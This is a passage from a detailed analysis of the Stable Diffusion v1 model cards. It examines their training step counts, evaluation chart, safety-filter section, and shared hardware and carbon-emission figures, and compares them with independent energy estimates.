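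If there was only one dataset, the recipes for v1-3 and v1-4 were identical except that v1-4 trained for 30,000 more steps, or about 61 million more examples. Better data then couldn't explain any improvement in v1-4. The two checkpoints could also come from a single run, with v1-3 saved after 195,000 steps and v1-4 after 225,000. The learning rate was constant after the first 10,000 steps, so the developers could have saved usable weights at either point without planning separate runs.

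The "440k" and "470k" in Stability AI's names for the two models are also 30,000 apart, which fits this idea well. Each number is exactly 245,000 higher than the step count on the model's card, as if a counter had already reached 245,000 when training resumed from v1-2. The reason for that starting value is unclear, since v1-2 alone had 515,000 steps.

If v1-3 and v1-4 came from a single run, that run would have started from v1-2, according to the cards, and passed through v1-3 on the way to v1-4, as Stability AI's wording implied. This seems more plausible than the company inventing the extra steps, but it is still an inference, because two separate runs with the same settings would have the same step counts.

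### The evaluation chart

All the cards include the same short evaluation. The developers generated 512x512 images from 10,000 random captions in the validation set of COCO2017, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. They used 50 steps of PLMS, a sampling method that reuses earlier noise predictions to save time, and tested guidance scales of 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

The results appear in a chart, with no scores in the text. The text describes the chart as showing "the relative improvements of the checkpoints" and adds that the developers had not optimized for FID. Rombach labelled the image "pareto" in the code of the first GitHub card, which suggests that it plots the trade-off between two measures as guidance increases.

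It is doubtful whether the chart originally included v1-4, because Rombach published it as v1-variants-scores.jpg with a card that listed only v1-1 to v1-3. The evaluation text did not change when v1-4 joined the list. The commit log of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (2022) shows that patrickvonplaten uploaded a chart with the same file name to the v1-4 repository on 22 August. That file and the one in the overview repository are both 71.2 kB, so they are probably identical. But someone could have redrawn the chart between the first card and the release without renaming it. Anyone citing the chart as evidence about v1-4 should check its legend first. The overview repository also has a later chart, v1-1-to-v1-5.png, whose name suggests that it covers v1-4.

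Even a complete chart could not isolate the effect of dropout, because v1-3 added both dropout and 195,000 training steps to v1-2, and either could explain an improvement. A fair test would continue v1-2 for the same number of steps without dropout. The evaluation also omits the guidance scale used in the code examples, 7.5, although it includes 7 and 8. COCO captions mostly describe ordinary scenes, so the results may not apply to the paintings and illustrations that many people wanted from the model.

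### JAX instructions and the safety filter

The v1-4 card has two sections that the other three lack. One explains how to run the model on TPUs, Google's AI chips, or ordinary graphics processors with JAX, a numerical computing library from Google, and Flax, a neural-network library built on it. The code copies the weights to every available chip and generates one image on each, storing numbers at reduced precision to save memory.

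Other small differences come from updates to the card. The v1-3 card recommends reduced precision below 10 GB of graphics memory. The v1-4 card uses it from the start and adds another memory-saving option for people with less than 4 GB. This does not mean that v1-4 itself needs less memory, since all four checkpoints have the same architecture.

The other extra section, "Safety Module", describes a filter that checks images after the model has made them. Nathan Lambert wrote the text in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, and a commit history on Hugging Face dates its addition to 30 August 2022, eight days after the public release. The filter's files had already been in the v1-4 repository since valhalla uploaded the weights on 20 August, according to the log for CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (2022).

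According to Lambert's text, the model is intended to be used with this filter, which is part of Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image generators. The filter uses CLIP's numerical representations to compare each finished image with a fixed list of "NSFW" (not safe for work) concepts, each with its own hand-set weight. The list is secret to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The section does not give an error rate or cover what happens to flagged images.

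Posting as natolambert, Lambert asked the others to tell him if this account was incorrect or in the wrong place, and patrickvonplaten thanked him and merged it. A reader then asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity, arguing that some users would want to be sure that certain things were blocked and others would want to know if it was hiding too much. In a follow-up comment, someone asked two colleagues whether they could add more information, but the copy of the v1-4 card still has Lambert's original wording. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, by Rando, Paleka and colleagues, also criticized the filter in 2022 as poorly documented.

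The filter was never specific to v1-4. Esser merged a change from patrickvonplaten that loads it in CompVis's GitHub code, and the filter has its own repository, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, which later received a model card. The other three checkpoints very likely came with it on Hugging Face too, since their cards use the same Diffusers pipeline. All four cards call for extra safety mechanisms in products, but only the v1-4 card mentions that one was already included.

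## The hardware and carbon figures that all four cards share

The four cards give different training recipes but share one list of hardware settings and one carbon estimate. CompVis repeated both word for word on the v1-1 and v1-3 cards, for example:

| Item | Entry on the cards |
|---|---|
| Optimizer | AdamW |
| Learning rate | Rises to 0.0001 over 10,000 steps, then stays constant |
| GPUs used for training | 32 x 8 A100s |
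| Batch size | 2,048 (32 x 8 x 2 x 4) |
| Gradient accumulations | 2 |
| Hardware type, for the carbon estimate | A100 PCIe 40GB |
| Hours used | 150,000 |
| Cloud provider and region | AWS, US-east |
| Carbon emitted | 11,250 kg CO2 equivalent |

The A100 is an Nvidia processor for data centers, and AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business. "CO2 equivalent" is a measure that counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

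### Batch size and learning rate

The cards don't label the four factors in the batch size, but other entries explain most of them. The developers most likely used 32 servers with 8 GPUs each, or 256 GPUs in total. The 2 is the number of gradient accumulations, which leaves 4 as the number of image-caption pairs each GPU handled at once.

Each GPU ran four pairs through the network and calculated the gradient, the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. It did the same for four more pairs and added the two gradients. The GPUs then combined their gradients and made one update, as if they had processed all 2,048 pairs together.

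The developers probably limited each GPU to four pairs because of memory. Patel, Yuen and colleagues, in *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)*, also started with four pairs per GPU when they replicated Stable Diffusion 2 on 40GB A100s. They reached 16 only after several memory-saving changes, including precomputing the latents.

AdamW updates each weight by an amount based on that weight's recent gradients. It also shrinks the weights slightly to discourage extreme values. The learning rate scales all these changes. Starting with a low rate avoids large, poorly directed updates early in training, when AdamW has few past gradients to use. The cards omit AdamW's other settings, and it is unclear whether the developers repeated the 10,000-step warmup each time they resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

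### How the developers reached 11,250 kilograms

The 150,000 hours must be GPU-hours, since 150,000 hours of elapsed time would be 17 years. Spread over 256 GPUs, they come to 586 hours each, or about 24 days of continuous training. According to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*, Emad Mostaque gave the same GPU count and total hours on Twitter and put the market price at about $600,000, which works out to about $4 per GPU-hour.

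For the emissions, the developers used an online calculator that Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, had presented as a way to get approximate figures. It multiplies three numbers:

emissions = hours × power per GPU × carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour

According to the text template on its website, ML CO2 Impact, the calculator uses a chip's thermal design power (TDP), the manufacturer's figure for its maximum power. The cards do not give the power or carbon intensity behind the estimate, but dividing 11,250 kg by 150,000 hours gives 0.075 kg per GPU-hour. NVIDIA (2021) lists a TDP of 250 watts for the 40GB PCIe version of the A100, so the carbon intensity must have been 0.3 kg per kilowatt-hour.

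That rate does not match either eastern AWS region in Lacoste and colleagues' published table, which lists 0.3678 kg for Northern Virginia and 0.5682 kg for Ohio. The closest AWS value is 0.2976 kg, for Oregon, which would give 11,160 kg, or exactly 11,250 kg if the rate is first rounded to 0.3. The developers may have picked the wrong region or rounded a different number. The calculator's values could also have changed by 2022, since its creators invited corrections to the data.

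A carbon intensity of 0.3 may still have been a reasonable guess, because the 2019 paper cites grid data from 2011 and American electricity has become cleaner since then. Whether the servers were in Virginia or Ohio matters more, and "US-east" could mean either. AWS offered A100 servers in Virginia from the start and added them in Ohio in March 2021, according to its *Amazon EC2 P4d Instances now available in the US East (Ohio)* (2021).

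### The wrong type of A100

Nvidia sold the A100 as a PCIe card, which plugs into an ordinary server, and as an SXM module, which sits with others on a special board. The SXM version has a thermal design power (TDP) of 400 watts, 60% more than that of the 40GB PCIe card.

AWS almost certainly rented out the SXM version. Each of the eight 40GB GPUs in its P4d servers can communicate with every other at 600 gigabytes per second, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P4 Instances*. NVIDIA's data sheet lists that speed for PCIe cards only when they are connected in pairs. Trader (2020), in *AWS Enables 4,000-GPU UltraClusters with New P4 A100 Instances*, also reported that the P4d was built on NVIDIA's eight-GPU HGX board, which takes SXM modules. The newer P4de, which AWS (2022) announced that May, had 80GB A100s with the same connections, and the 80GB SXM module also has a TDP of 400 watts. "PCIe"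 on the model cards is therefore probably a mistake, perhaps because the developers chose the wrong entry in the calculator.

Correcting the power alone raises the total from 11.25 to 18 tonnes. The carbon intensity makes a further difference:

| Power per GPU | Electricity | At 0.3 kg/kWh, as the cards imply | Virginia, 0.3678 kg/kWh | Ohio, 0.5682 kg/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 W (PCIe) | 37,500 kWh | 11.25 t | 13.8 t | 21.3 t |
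| 400 W (SXM) | 60,000 kWh | 18.0 t | 22.1 t | 34.1 t |

### Dividing the total among the versions

The estimate is headed "Stable Diffusion v1", but it may not cover the whole series, and it may not be specific to v1-4 either. Rombach's *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card* on GitHub gave the same 150,000 hours and 11,250 kg when its list ended at v1-3. Neither number changed on release day, when patrickvonplaten added v1-4 to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card* on Hugging Face.

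If the hours covered only the first three versions, they paid for 1,141,000 steps, or 0.13 GPU-hours per step. At that rate, v1-4's 225,000 steps would add about 29,600 GPU-hours and 2.2 tonnes. This assumes that every step cost the same, but v1-1's first 237,000 steps used smaller images and must have been cheaper. One replication, described below, found that a step at 512x512 used about 3.4 times as much electricity as one at 256x256. The table shows both assumptions, using the cards' own rate of 0.075 kg per GPU-hour and treating time as proportional to electricity:

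| Version | GPU-hours, equal steps | Tonnes | GPU-hours, larger images cost 3.4 times as much | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1-1 | 56,700 | 4.25 | 40,700 | 3.05 |
| v1-2 | 67,700 | 5.08 | 79,300 | 5.95 |
| v1-3 | 25,600 | 1.92 | 30,000 | 2.25 |
| v1-4, extra | 29,600 | 2.22 | 34,600 | 2.60 |

This could be wrong in at least two ways. If v1-3 and v1-4 came from a single run, v1-4 needed only 30,000 extra steps, which would add 0.3 to 0.35 tonnes. Or the round figure of 150,000 hours may already include v1-4, if that training was under way when Rombach wrote the first card.

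*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) records that the published estimate for v1-5 is also 11.25 tonnes. That version was trained for 595,000 steps after v1-2, more than twice as many as v1-4, so somebody evidently copied the figure again.

### Independent estimates

In *Estimating the Environmental Impact of Generative-AI Services Using an LCA-Based Methodology* (2024), Berthelot, Jay and colleagues ran a small part of the training on a server with eight 40GB SXM A100s, measured its electricity use with a power meter, and scaled up the result using the developers' step counts. They estimated that v1-4's 225,000 steps used 12,800 kWh.

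A later article on the project, *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services*, reports 15,000 kWh for v1-1, with each training step using 0.000526 kWh per server at 256x256 and 0.00178 kWh per server at 512x512. Applying these rates to the other versions gives about 29,300 kWh for v1-2 and 11,100 kWh for v1-3. The first three versions would have used 55,500 kWh in total, and all four 68,300 kWh. At the calculator's carbon intensity for Virginia, these totals correspond to 20 and 25 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, roughly twice the cards' figure.

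These totals leave out the network between servers, because the team measured one server and multiplied by 32. The team's server also had different main processors from Amazon's. Over 150,000 hours, the totals imply an average of 370 watts per GPU if the hours covered three versions and 455 watts if they covered four, including each GPU's share of the rest of the server. Both averages are plausible, so they support the 150,000-hour figure but don't show which versions it covered.

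The measurements also show why TDP is a crude measure. It overstates the power drawn by the GPUs, which ran well below their maximum during training, but leaves out the processors, memory and fans around them. For v1-1 these two errors nearly cancelled out, and the TDP estimate was only 6% above the metered figure. According to the article, this result depends on the hardware and the task.

To reach 13 tonnes, Wang and colleagues estimated the number of calculations in the training, converted it into electricity using the chip's efficiency, and allowed for cooling and delays. Their estimate is only 16% above the cards' figure, but it confirms that figure only weakly. Across models with published emissions, their median error was 32% even after they dropped the most extreme cases, and about a quarter of their estimates were off by more than a factor of two. They also gave v1-5 the same 13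 tonnes, despite its different training.

The number of hours also depends heavily on the software. Patel and colleagues estimated that their optimized code could train a model like Stable Diffusion 2 in 21,000 hours on 40GB A100s. That model trained on 1.1 billion images at 256x256 and 1.7 billion at 512x512. If each larger image counts as 3.4 times the work of a smaller one, this is almost as much training as v1-1 to v1-3 together, in a seventh of the hours. The estimate excludes restarts and evaluation, and the models differ somewhat, but more efficient code probably explains most of the gap. Training such a model therefore probably doesn't require as many hours as the cards report.

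### What the estimate leaves out

The calculator's formula omits cooling and other data center overheads. Wang and colleagues estimate that these add 20% to 70% to the computers' own electricity use, which would raise the 20 tonnes for the first three versions to between 24 and 35.

The carbon estimate also leaves out chip manufacturing, though this probably matters less for carbon than for other kinds of damage. *More than Carbon* (2025), a life-cycle study of the A100, attributed 96% of the climate impact of training GPT-4 to using the hardware, while manufacturing accounted for 94% of the human toxicity. The split for Stable Diffusion would depend on its electricity supply and on how long Amazon kept the chips.

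Failed runs and early experiments could be a bigger omission. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) found that development work caused a substantial part of the total impact of the researchers' own language models. The cards do not specify whether the 150,000 hours include any such work.

Emissions from using a popular model after release can far exceed those from training it. *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* estimated 463 tonnes, including training, for one year of Stable Diffusion as an online service with 75 million visits and 150 million pictures. About 45% came from users' devices and the networks connecting them to the service. The estimate excludes use of the downloaded weights on people's own computers, which is hard to count.

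The cards' figure also ignores any renewable energy that Amazon bought. This is reasonable, but it complicates comparisons. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its language model Llama 3.3 based on the local grids, and effectively zero after counting its renewable energy purchases. Only the 11,390-tonne figure is comparable with CompVis's 11.25 tonnes.

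### How often developers disclose emissions

Few developers publish even this much. Wang and colleagues found that less than 0.2% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face disclosed any environmental footprint. The total includes many re-uploads and converted copies, so the share among newly trained models could be higher.

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 754 notable models released from 2010 to early 2025. Direct disclosure of energy use or emissions, which included rough estimates like CompVis's as well as measurements, peaked in 2022, the year Stable Diffusion was released, at 10% of that year's models. In May 2025, 84% of the language-model use the paper examined on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, went to models with no environmental disclosure.

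*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that ten companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact, including Midjourney, OpenAI and Google, which all offer image generators. Google has published energy and emissions per prompt for its Gemini apps, but *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes that these figures leave out training. That paper ranks Meta as the most transparent developer on training emissions because it publishes GPU-hours, hardware type and emissions for each Llama release. The Stable Diffusion cards also give these three items, but all four releases share one set of figures.
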